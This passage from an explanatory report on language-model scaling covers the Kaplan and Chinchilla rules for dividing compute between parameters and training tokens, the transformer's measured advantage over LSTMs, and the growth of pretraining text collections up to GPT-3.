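| PaLM | 3.1x | 2.6x | 8x | 54% |

The shares are calculated in orders of magnitude (OOMs). For PaLM, 0.49 of the 0.90 OOMs of extra compute went into parameters and 0.41 into tokens. PaLM's token count was calculated by dividing its compute by its size, so the fact that these two figures add up to the total confirms nothing. Megatron-Turing NLG's parameter share exceeds 100% because Microsoft and NVIDIA tripled the model's size and slightly reduced the amount of training text.

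Before PaLM, developers usually trained their models on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues list that figure for GPT-3, Gopher and Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. They attribute the practice to GPT-3's training setup and the advice of Kaplan and colleagues. Published token counts are less reliable than model sizes. The figures for Gopher differ only slightly, but Hoffmann and colleagues give LaMDA 168 billion tokens, a quarter of the number in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Depending on the source, LaMDA was trained on either unusually little text or unusually much.

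### The best size for a given budget

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to decide how to divide it. Hoffmann and colleagues described the choice with a formula for the loss, a measure of error that falls as the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that really come next:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. A, B, α and β are positive constants that researchers estimate from experiments. With a larger α, A/N^α shrinks faster as parameters are added.

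With compute C fixed, D = C/(6N), so each added parameter leaves less compute for text. Putting this into the formula gives

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

As N rises, the size penalty falls and the text penalty grows. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying by N gives the point of lowest loss:

αA·N^(−α) = βB·(6N/C)^β

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the size penalty by exactly as much as the resulting loss of text would raise the text penalty. Solving for N gives

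N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

The best number of tokens is (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)). The two exponents add up to one, as they must, since N × D = C/6.

The exponent for size has α only in its denominator, so a larger α makes the best size grow more slowly with the budget, even though a large α seems to favor size. When α is larger, each increase in size removes more of the size penalty, so a developer needs fewer extra parameters before a shortage of text limits the model more than its size does.

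Hoffmann and colleagues fitted α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give an exponent of 0.45. With 100 times as much compute, the best model is then 8 times as large. If a new architecture raised α to 0.40 and changed nothing else, the exponent would fall to 0.41, and the best model would be only 6.7 times as large. An architecture can also improve by lowering A, which reduces the penalty at every model size. Halving A would cut the best size by two thirds at any budget.

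Such an architecture can still lead to larger models by making larger budgets worthwhile. When the division is optimal, the avoidable loss (the loss above E) is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Raising α from 0.34 to 0.40 increases the exponent αβ/(α+β) from 0.154 to 0.165, so the same proportional increase in compute removes a larger fraction of the avoidable loss, which gives a developer who values such reductions a reason to spend more. However, the developer would now need 156 times as much compute, instead of 100 times, to reach the eightfold growth in size of the earlier example.

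This conclusion depends on which constant changes. An architecture that learns more from added text has a larger β, which raises the exponent for size. If the transformer improved both constants, the best division could shift toward either size or data. A finding that transformers improve faster with compute than older networks would not show which, since compute is used for both parameters and tokens.

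### The Kaplan rule and the Chinchilla rule

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published the first widely used rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and found that the best model size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73. By this rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute should make the model about 29 times as large and train it on only about 3.5 times as many tokens. They advised building very large models and stopping training well before performance leveled off.

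Their paper also warned that if the amount of training text grows so slowly with compute, a large enough model should run short of it. The compute trend would then predict a lower loss than the data trend allows. They estimated that the two trends would meet at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take an order of magnitude, and that the rule must fail at or before that point. That estimate is less than three times GPT-3's training compute.

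Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, tested the rule again with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best size in several ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. The exponent was 0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size at the bottom of each curve. The exponent was 0.49.
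- They fitted the loss formula to all the results. The exponent was 0.46.

Under the Chinchilla rule, named after the model that DeepMind built to test it, a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on should grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times the compute, a developer should train a model with about ten times the parameters on about ten times the tokens.

The estimates implied that the best model for Gopher's compute would have 40 to 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher and nearly the same architecture and text sources. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench,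 it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It also did better than the much larger Megatron-Turing NLG on three of four tests of common sense.

One limit of the test is that DeepMind had only these two comparable runs at large scale. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some test material, which is why Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on pure text-prediction tests. They also trained it with a slightly better algorithm. Still, if the Kaplan rule had been right, cutting the model to a quarter of the size at equal compute should have made results much worse, but they improved almost everywhere.

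### What the rules recommended for the models that developers built

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the Kaplan rule as N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues list 67 billion parameters as the best size for Gopher's compute, and this figure is scaled to other budgets using their exponent of 0.5. The table compares the resulting sizes with the models' actual sizes.

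| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Actual parameters | Kaplan rule | Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion | About 510 billion | About 50 billion |
| Gopher | 5.8 × 10²³ | 280 billion | About 800 billion | 67 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 × 10²³ | 530 billion | About 1.1 trillion | About 80 billion |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion | About 2.3 trillion | About 140 billion |

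All four models were larger than the Chinchilla rule recommends and smaller than the Kaplan rule recommends. Developers evidently did not follow the Kaplan rule exactly, and extrapolating it from models of 1.5 billion parameters to models a hundred times as large was risky in any case. PaLM was about four times as large as the Chinchilla rule recommends, a difference of 0.6 OOMs. The largest dense models grew by 3.7 OOMs from GPT-1 to PaLM, so dividing compute wrongly between size and data at the end of the period explains about a sixth of that growth, or more if GPT-1 was too small for its own compute.

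### Why the rules differ

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for nearly all their models, and estimated the loss of shorter runs from measurements taken partway through. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the loss was worse than in a run planned to end there. Kaplan and colleagues had tested different schedules and found little effect, but they compared models at the end of training, and their rule applies to models whose training stops early. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while the best size seems to grow more slowly at larger budgets.

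Gundlach and colleagues summarise two 2024 investigations, by Porian and colleagues and by Pearce and Song, into why Kaplan and colleagues overestimated how fast the best model size grows with compute. These identified two causes besides the small size of the models tested. One is the warmup, an opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 steps of warmup, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Short runs on small compute budgets therefore used much of their text for warmup. This made small models with longer runs look better at low compute, which exaggerated how steeply the best size rose as compute increased.

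The other cause is that the Kaplan parameter counts exclude embeddings. One of the smallest transformers in the Kaplan experiments had two layers of width 128. By the formula for the standard shape, these layers have about 0.4 million parameters, but the embedding for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens adds 6.4 million. A model with GPT-2's dimensions, 48 layers of width 1,600, has 1.47 billion parameters in its layers and only 80 million in its embedding. Between these two models, the count without embeddings rises 3,750-fold and the full count only about 230-fold. The same growth in model size therefore gives a larger exponent when embeddings are excluded.

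The Chinchilla rule is also approximate. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that even their exponent of about 0.5 may overstate the best model size at very large budgets. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites other 2024 work that also found that parameters and tokens should grow roughly in proportion, but with fewer tokens per parameter when the text is better. Text quality therefore affects the ratio of tokens to parameters more than the rate at which model size should grow.

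### The growth that compute does not explain

Compute that grows 5x a year grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. At that rate, model size should grow by about 0.5 OOMs a year under the Kaplan rule (0.73 × 0.7) and by 0.35 under the Chinchilla rule. Villalobos and colleagues measured growth in model size of 0.9 OOMs a year after 2018, which is 0.4 more than expected even under the Kaplan rule, which favours size more strongly.

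Some of the difference probably comes from the samples. The 5x figure covers leading language models since 2020, while the 0.9 figure covers notable models in all fields from 2018 to 2022, including mixture-of-experts models, which are large for their compute. For all fields in nearly the same years, Sevilla and colleagues found that compute grew by 0.8 OOMs a year, which implies growth of 0.6 in size under the Kaplan rule. Gholami and colleagues used more similar sets of models for their figures on leading transformers, which grew by 1.4 OOMs a year in compute and 1.3 in size. The Kaplan rule would give about 1.05 for size, so a smaller difference remains.

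The habit of training on 300 billion tokens can explain much of the remaining growth. If the amount of training text stays constant, model size grows at the same rate as compute, 0.7 or 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, which is within the margin of error of the measured 0.9. Developers put a larger share of new compute into size than the Kaplan rule recommended, though their models were still smaller than it recommended.

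Kaplan and colleagues also wrote that researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than was efficient because of hardware constraints. If those constraints eased after 2018, developers could have moved to larger models without any increase in compute. But this can't explain the whole difference. An extra 0.4 OOMs a year over four years is a factor of 40, and PaLM in 2022 was still only about a quarter of the size that the Kaplan rule gave for its compute. So models in 2018 would have had to be less than a hundredth of the size that the rule gave for theirs, which is hard to believe.

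### Budgets as a proximate cause

Even when a larger budget fully explains a larger model, someone chose to raise the budget. According to Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI received $500 million of cloud computing credits from Microsoft. GPT-3's training run cost an estimated $4.6 million, less than 1% of that. Cottier and colleagues assume that experiments and failed attempts raise a model's total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, which would still put GPT-3 below 4% of the credits. OpenAI had other uses for the credits and may not have had all of them when it trained GPT-3, but a shortage of money alone is unlikely to have determined the model's size.

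Spending is also not an independent cause, since a better architecture, convincing experiments on size, or the wish to outdo a competitor can each lead to a larger budget. In 2017, a company had already paid for a training run nearly as large as GPT-3's to train AlphaGo Zero, three years before anyone did so for a language model.

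## Whether transformers gain more from size than earlier architectures

Nobody spent as much on a language model in 2017 as DeepMind spent on AlphaGo Zero, possibly because an LSTM would not have improved enough to justify the cost. The transformer could have made such spending more worthwhile. Compared with an LSTM, it may gain more accuracy from the same increase in size or compute, train faster on parallel chips, or be easier to train when it is large, so that fewer expensive runs fail.

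Transformers gain more from size than LSTMs only if their advantage grows as models get larger. A constant advantage could still have made large models worth building. If a transformer always needed a tenth of the compute an LSTM needs for the same result, it would be more efficient at every size, but ten times more compute would improve both architectures by the same proportion.

### Early and late tokens in a passage

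In their 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues briefly compared transformers with LSTMs trained on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. With equal numbers of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did but did worse on later tokens.

This fits the LSTM's design, which compresses all earlier text into a state of fixed length. Kaplan and colleagues also found that predictions improved faster over the course of a passage in larger transformers than in smaller ones. So size seems to help transformers partly by improving their use of the preceding text, which is where the LSTM is weakest.

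The standard tests of the LSTM era could hardly show the benefit of a long context. Many researchers used a collection of about a billion words from *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013). Each sentence in it stands alone, so the ability to look back 1,000 tokens doesn't help. They reported perplexity, a form of the loss. A perplexity of 48 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 48 equally likely words. In *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017), an LSTM that could see at most 12 preceding words reached a perplexity of 49, and one that read the whole sentence up to that point reached 48.

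### How much more compute an LSTM needs

In a November 2025 paper, since revised, Gundlach and colleagues measured how the transformer's advantage changes with scale. They used the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute an older method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the newer one needs. If an LSTM takes 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to reach a loss that a transformer reaches with 10¹⁶, the gain is 8x.

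They trained both architectures on C4, a large collection of web pages, with the same tokenizer and about 40 tokens of text per parameter. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths in short runs, then fitted a curve that gave a learning rate for every size. They then fitted this formula to the best loss at each level of compute:

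L − E = a·C^(−k)

Gundlach and colleagues set E, the unavoidable loss, at 1.9. The constants a and k differ between architectures, and the exponent k sets how fast the avoidable loss falls as compute grows. They measured k as 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the avoidable loss would therefore take about 1,700 times as much compute with the transformer and about 31,000 times as much with the LSTM.

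Different exponents make the gain depend on scale. If the two architectures reach the same loss, then a_T·C_T^(−k_T) = a_L·C_L^(−k_L), where T stands for the transformer and L for the LSTM. Solving for C_L and dividing by C_T gives

gain = C_L/C_T = constant × C_T^(k_T/k_L − 1)

With the measured exponents, the gain is proportional to C_T, the transformer's compute, raised to a power of about 0.39, so it grows about 2.4-fold each time that compute grows tenfold. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale.

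The gain was 7.9x at an avoidable loss of 3.4 and 29x at a stricter threshold of 2.5. Extending the fitted lines to the compute of notable models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77x. At the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the lines give 352x for a transformer whose developer followed the Kaplan rule. Choosing the size by the Chinchilla rule instead would improve the result by a further factor of 3.7.

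Later refinements to the transformer had much less effect on its returns to scale. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" version that reversed four newer design choices, such as the method for encoding each token's position. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. If these measurements are right, the increase in returns came from the change of architecture in 2017, not later refinements.

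### Estimates from older results

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the gain from published results instead of new experiments. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they fitted a scaling formula to about 230 language models, 103 of them transformers, using their scores on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of news text. They estimated that the transformer lowers the avoidable loss by 4.6%. Loss falls so slowly with compute that the same improvement without the transformer would take about seven times as much compute.

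*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts the transformer's gain in compute efficiency at 20x to 50x, based on the translation results in the original transformer paper. The smaller transformer there took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, and an earlier system that did no better took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a ratio of 23. The larger transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and performed about as well as a group of convolutional networks that took 1.2 × 10²¹, a ratio of 52. The second comparison isn't with an LSTM, and combining several separately trained networks takes a lot of compute for a small gain in accuracy, which makes the ratio larger.

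| Source | Evidence | Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small models trained for the comparison | About 10¹⁵ | 7.9x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same | About 3 × 10¹⁶ | 29x |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Published translation results | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ | 20x to 50x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolation | 2017 level | About 77x |
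| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolation, Kaplan rule | 1.3 × 10²² | 352x |
| Ho and colleagues | Fit to published language models | 10²² | 6.6x (3.2x to 28.2x) |
| Ho and colleagues | The same | 10²⁵ | 7.2x (3.3x to 45.7x) |

At about 10²² FLOP, the estimates of 6.6x and 352x differ by a factor of more than 50. Much of this gap comes from the formula that Ho and colleagues used, which gives both architectures the same exponents and lets the transformer differ only by a constant factor. The advantage it estimates therefore can't grow much with scale. Nobody had trained LSTMs with anything like 10²² FLOP, so their 6.6x is also an extrapolation. It is close to the 7.9x that Gundlach and colleagues measured for very small models. Ho and colleagues also tested formulas with other exponents, which predicted the data almost as well. They warned that they had not controlled for the length of the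 text that each model could see, and that longer passages might show a larger gain.

Gundlach and colleagues describe their 77x figure as slightly above the 60x from Ho and colleagues. The comparison is misleading because Ho and colleagues were quoting a 61x result from Hernandez and Brown, who compared a 2017 transformer with a 2014 translation system. That result also includes three years of other improvements. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is about a ninth as large.

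Ho and colleagues also attributed 79% of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer to additional parameters and about 21% to better methods. This doesn't show that size mattered more than architecture, because developers may have added some of those parameters only because the transformer made them worth adding.

### Weaknesses of the LSTM measurements

The LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues trained were small, and nearly all of their parameters were in the embedding. The largest had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, which put 19.3 million parameters in the embedding and about 1.2 million in its single recurrent layer. The largest transformer had about 16 million parameters outside its embedding, in 16 layers. In both architectures the embedding table also serves as the output layer, which scores every possible next token, so most of the LSTM's computation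 went into this scoring and little into processing the text. The recurrent layer would have more parameters than the embedding only at widths above about 6,000. Extrapolating the trend to large models assumes that it holds even when most of the parameters are no longer in the embedding.

Gundlach and colleagues used one-layer LSTMs because two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size they tested. But larger LSTMs seem to need more layers. In *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, whose LSTMs had a state of 2,048 numbers, a second layer lowered perplexity from 48 to 43. A developer who built a large LSTM would have added layers, so the one-layer line probably underestimates what large LSTMs could do.

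The settings for the LSTM are also less certain than those for the transformer. The transformer's exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that other researchers had measured, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs to compare with. They lowered the loss of an LSTM of width 64 from 6.5 to 5.9 just by removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They acknowledged that thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling, and noted that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well.

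Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens, which hides much of the transformer's advantage on later tokens. But when training the LSTMs, they traced errors back through at most 32 tokens, which favors the transformer because the LSTMs had little chance to learn longer connections.

The extrapolation adds more uncertainty. By the formula 6ND, the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and the fitted line gives it an avoidable loss of about 2.9. Reaching 2.5 would take several times as much compute, so even the 29x figure appears to need some extrapolation. The 2023 level of compute is roughly 100,000 times that of the largest runs. Gundlach and colleagues put the total for all improvements up to 2023 at 3,360x and tested how it depends on the difference between the two exponents. When they changed the difference by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485x to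 35,860x if they held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value, and from 17x to 2.16 million x if they held the constant a fixed instead. The change from the LSTM to the transformer and the change of allocation rule still made up most of the progress in these tests.

The formal margin of error on the exponents, at most 0.001, doesn't cover this problem, because a curve can fit existing data well and still predict badly. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) gave an example from image recognition in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted their data, which went up to 500 million training examples, almost equally well. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 gave the best predictions for one to two billion examples, only two to four times as many.

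Small-scale evidence therefore supports the growing advantage, but 77x and 352x are best read as rough indications of how large it could become.

### Whether architecture changes the exponent at all

Some studies have found that architecture makes little difference to returns to scale. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models of about 300 million parameters on 1 million to 512 million sentence pairs. The models included a transformer and a hybrid that used a transformer to process the original sentence and an LSTM to generate the translation. The same exponent fitted both, so a developer could make up for the weaker design with a constant factor of extra data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a similar 2017 finding by Hestness and colleagues.

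This result is only partly relevant to the growth in model size, because Bansal and colleagues measured returns to data and kept model size about the same. Half of their hybrid was also still a transformer, and the hybrid could use attention to read the whole original sentence. They cautioned that the result might not hold for very different architectures.

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, ran a comparison closer to that of Gundlach and colleagues, but on speech. They trained LSTMs and transformers on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next moments of sound. The exponent for compute was 0.197 for the transformer and 0.167 for the LSTM, so halving the avoidable loss took about 34 times as much compute with the transformer and 64 times as much with the LSTM. The LSTM was better at small sizes. Both architectures had the same estimated lower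 limit on loss, which suggests that the limit comes from the recordings rather than the network.

The agreement on direction is useful because Droppo and Elibol made their LSTMs deeper as well as wider, with one layer for every 256 units of width. But with their exponents, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows only 1.5-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 2.4-fold in the text experiments. Over five orders of magnitude of compute, the gain would grow 8-fold at the first rate and nearly 90-fold at the second. Speech may differ from text, but the gap gives an idea of how uncertain the growth of the advantage is.

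*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) also found that gains from scale depended on architecture. It compared more than 100 models of over ten designs, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, all trained on the same web text. None was an LSTM, but several omitted attention or replaced it with something that needed less computation. The plain transformer improved fastest with compute, although other designs beat it at some sizes. Between versions with about 220 million and 740 million parameters, its pretraining measure improved by 8.4%, compared with 2.7% for the Performer, which approximates attention with less computation. A network of lightweight convolutions hardly improved between 741 million and 2.3 billion parameters.

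These results contradict the idea that returns to scale depend only on data. They also suggest that the advantage is specific to the plain transformer, since several of the designs that scaled poorly were modified transformers. But Tay and colleagues trained all their models with a setup closely based on one from an earlier transformer project, so other designs might have scaled better with settings chosen for them.

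### A recurrent network that trains in parallel

Recurrent networks can scale at least as well as transformers. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues compared transformers with the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute across this whole range, which extends far beyond the older LSTM comparisons.

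The xLSTM still has a running state, but it updates that state in a new way that lets it process a passage in parallel during training. It also alternates its recurrent layers with ordinary feed-forward layers, as a transformer does. The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the passage's length. The xLSTM's recurrent layers avoid this, which leaves more compute for parameters. Beck and colleagues found that the best xLSTM for a given amount of compute was larger than the best transformer. With the same number of parameters, the best models of both kinds had about the same loss.

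Some of this advantage depends on how the architectures were tested. Most of the runs used passages of 8,192 tokens, eight times as long as those Kaplan and colleagues used, and attention requires much more computation at that length. The training settings for both architectures came from an earlier xLSTM project, and three of the five authors work at NXAI, the company that develops the xLSTM. Even so, a recurrent network only has to match transformers at 7 billion parameters to show that large language models don't need attention in principle.

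This suggests that the older LSTM's trouble came from particular features of its design, including the need to train one token at a time, and not from recurrence itself. Nobody had designed the xLSTM in 2017, so this doesn't mean that developers could have built such models then.

### Training speed and ease of training

Comparisons at equal compute don't account for speed, because they count an operation the same whether a chip performs it immediately or has to wait for an earlier step to finish. Kaplan and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much this waiting slowed LSTMs. Developers can use more chips by processing more text before each time they adjust the parameters, but beyond a certain amount, extra text helps less and less. For the largest models they could train, that amount was one to two million tokens.

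A million tokens is roughly 1,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. An LSTM layer takes one token from each passage at a time, so it processes only about 1,000 tokens at once and needs 1,024 steps in a row to finish. On the 512 chips that NVIDIA used for Megatron-LM, that would be about two tokens per chip at each step, which would leave most of each chip's capacity idle. The million-token limit may differ for LSTMs, since Kaplan and colleagues measured it on transformers. Developers can cut the text into shorter pieces to process more of them at once, but training then can't trace errors across the cuts, which makes connections between distant words even harder for an LSTM to learn.

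Faster training raises the returns to scale per dollar and per month, even if the returns per operation stay the same. Developers care about cost and time when deciding how large a model to build, so the transformer's speed could have mattered as much to that decision as any difference in scaling exponents.

The evidence that large transformers are easier to train is less direct. Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of a transformer hardly affects its loss when the number of parameters is fixed. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. A developer could therefore enlarge a transformer without searching for the right proportions. Tay and colleagues found that several other designs did well when small but failed to improve as they grew. They suggested that this risk might explain why most leading language models kept a fairly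 plain transformer.

Transformers are hard to train with some methods. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale one up with stochastic gradient descent, a simple training algorithm, when they processed more than 128 passages at a time. Much of the transformer's reliability depends on better algorithms and years of experience. None of these experiments included an ordinary dense LSTM with billions of parameters, so nobody has directly tested whether large LSTMs would have failed more often.

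### Large language models before the transformer

Developers were already building large language models when the LSTM was the standard design. In 2013, *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* aimed for the best possible scores regardless of model size or training time. It described what was believed to be the largest recurrent language model reported so far. In 2016, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues at Google trained LSTMs with about a billion parameters for *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*. Their best single model lowered the record perplexity on the same benchmark from 51.3 to 30.0.

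That model had about nine times as many parameters as GPT-1, which came out two years later. But its size is weak evidence about returns to scale. The previous record holder had about 20 times as many parameters and did much worse, so the improvement came from better design. Most of the model's billion parameters were also in the tables for a very large vocabulary. Outside the embedding and output layers, the best LSTM from this work had 151 million parameters and GPT-1 had 85 million, so by this measure rapid growth began only after GPT-1.

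In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues built mixture-of-experts models with up to 137 billion parameters. These models beat the best earlier results with less computation, so the extra parameters were useful.

However, almost all of those parameters were in the experts, which are ordinary feed-forward networks that process each position separately and so can run in parallel. Shazeer and colleagues had enlarged this part of the model and kept the recurrent part small. Their results show that a high parameter count didn't require a transformer, but not that a dense LSTM with 100 billion parameters would have been practical or performed well.

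Whether a company could have afforded to train an LSTM to match GPT-3 depends on the size of the compute-equivalent gain. GPT-3's training run cost an estimated $4.6 million. If an LSTM needed 6.6 times as much compute to match it, as Ho and colleagues estimate for 10²² FLOP, the run would have cost roughly $30 million. That is less than the rough estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, so a rich company could have paid for it if it thought the run was worthwhile. With Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 352 times, the run would have cost about $1.6 billion, and the transformer would have been indispensable. Both calculations assume that an LSTM uses chips as efficiently as a transformer, so the real costs would have been higher.

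### The hardware lottery

A method can also succeed because it suits the machines people happen to have. Hooker (2020) named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery*, arguing that hardware and software have often determined which research ideas succeed, and that a good idea can look like a failure when the available computers run it badly.

There is a good case that the transformer gained more from size than the LSTM because of the hardware of 2017. The chips that developers used for neural networks were fastest at large matrix multiplications, so they suited transformers better than the LSTM, which works through long chains of small steps. If chips had been much better at fast sequential work, a large LSTM might have been practical, and the transformer might not have had the same advantage.

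Hardware can't explain the whole difference. Transformers did better when Kaplan and colleagues compared the architectures at equal numbers of parameters and when Gundlach and colleagues compared them at equal compute, and neither comparison depends on speed. The transformer's fit with parallel chips wasn't simply luck either, since Vaswani and colleagues presented parallel training as one of its main advantages. The success of the xLSTM supports a weaker version of the hardware argument, because recurrent networks became competitive after researchers redesigned them to train in parallel.

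An early advantage in hardware can also grow. Hooker warned that specialised chips make it more expensive to pursue unusual ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends this warning to language models, since chips optimised for transformers could lead developers to neglect other designs that might be better in the long run. An early advantage also affects the evidence about scaling. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for transformers and far less time on large LSTMs, so a comparison made today partly reflects how much work has gone into each design since 2017.

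## Unlabelled text, chip memory and training across many chips

Besides a better architecture, OpenAI needed two things to build GPT-3: hundreds of billions of tokens of text, and a way to train a model far too large for any single chip. The lack of either could have kept language models small before 2018.

### How a shortage of text limits size

Before 2018, most language systems learned from examples that people had labelled or paired. A program that sorts film reviews needs reviews marked as positive or negative, and a translation program needs sentences paired with their translations. When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, they had about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English and German. Predicting text needs no labels because the next word of the document is the right answer, so any page that a computer can copy can be used for training. A passage of 1,000 tokens contains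 about 1,000 such answers.

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, use a formula from Kaplan and colleagues to show how too little text makes a larger model pointless:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

L is again the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training set. The other symbols are constants fitted to experiments. If a developer keeps adding parameters but no text, the first term shrinks towards zero and the loss levels off at (D_c/D)^(α_D), after which only more text can lower it.

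Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a transformer with N parameters needs about 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens of training text to avoid noticeable overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns that don't carry over to new text. By this rule, a model ten times as large needs 5.5 times as much text. A billion tokens is enough for only about 15 million parameters, and 22 billion tokens is enough for about a billion.

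The limit is soft. GPT-1, with 117 million parameters, made 100 passes through roughly a billion tokens of books and still did well. But nobody would have expected a model of GPT-3's size to learn much from the same books.

### Pretraining before and after the transformer

Two of the systems that made pretraining popular in 2018 used LSTMs. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder trained one of them, ULMFiT, to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia. They then continued this training on text from the target task, such as film reviews, before training the model to classify that text. With 100 labelled examples, ULMFiT matched a model trained from scratch on at least ten times as many.

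ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had 94 million parameters and was trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark. It combined an LSTM that read forwards with one that read backwards. When other systems used its internal vectors in place of fixed word vectors, their errors fell by 6% to 20% on six tasks.

The GPT-1 paper compares the effects of pretraining and architecture more directly. Radford and colleagues replaced the transformer with an LSTM, kept the pretraining, and got an average of 69.1 points across their language tasks. That was less than 6 points below the pretrained transformer and 9 points above the transformer without pretraining, so pretraining made more difference than the architecture. The LSTM had only one layer, and a better one might have come closer to the pretrained transformer.

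Pretraining was therefore a separate cause of growth from the transformer. Without the transformer, developers in 2018 would still have had a good reason to train larger models on unlabelled text, though LSTMs might have benefited less from the extra size. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google had already pretrained LSTMs on unlabelled text in 2015, and Shoeybi and colleagues trace the practice back to tables of word vectors learned around 2010. At first developers reused only these tables for new tasks, but by 2018 they were reusing the entire network.

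The training collections grew quickly once pretraining had proved useful:

| Model | Year | Training text | Size of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULMFiT | 2018 | Wikipedia articles | 0.1 billion words |
| ELMo | 2018 | One Billion Word Benchmark | About 0.8 billion words |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | Books | About 0.8 billion words |
| BERT | 2018 | Books and Wikipedia | 3.3 billion words |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | WebText | 40 GB |
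| Megatron-LM | 2019 | Wikipedia, news, stories and web pages | 174 GB |
| T5 | 2019 | C4 | About 750 GB |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia | About 500 billion tokens |

OpenAI built WebText from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated well. Google made C4 by filtering one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used it to train T5, an 11-billion-parameter transformer. A gigabyte of English holds roughly 170 million words, so WebText has about 7 billion words and C4 more than 100 billion.

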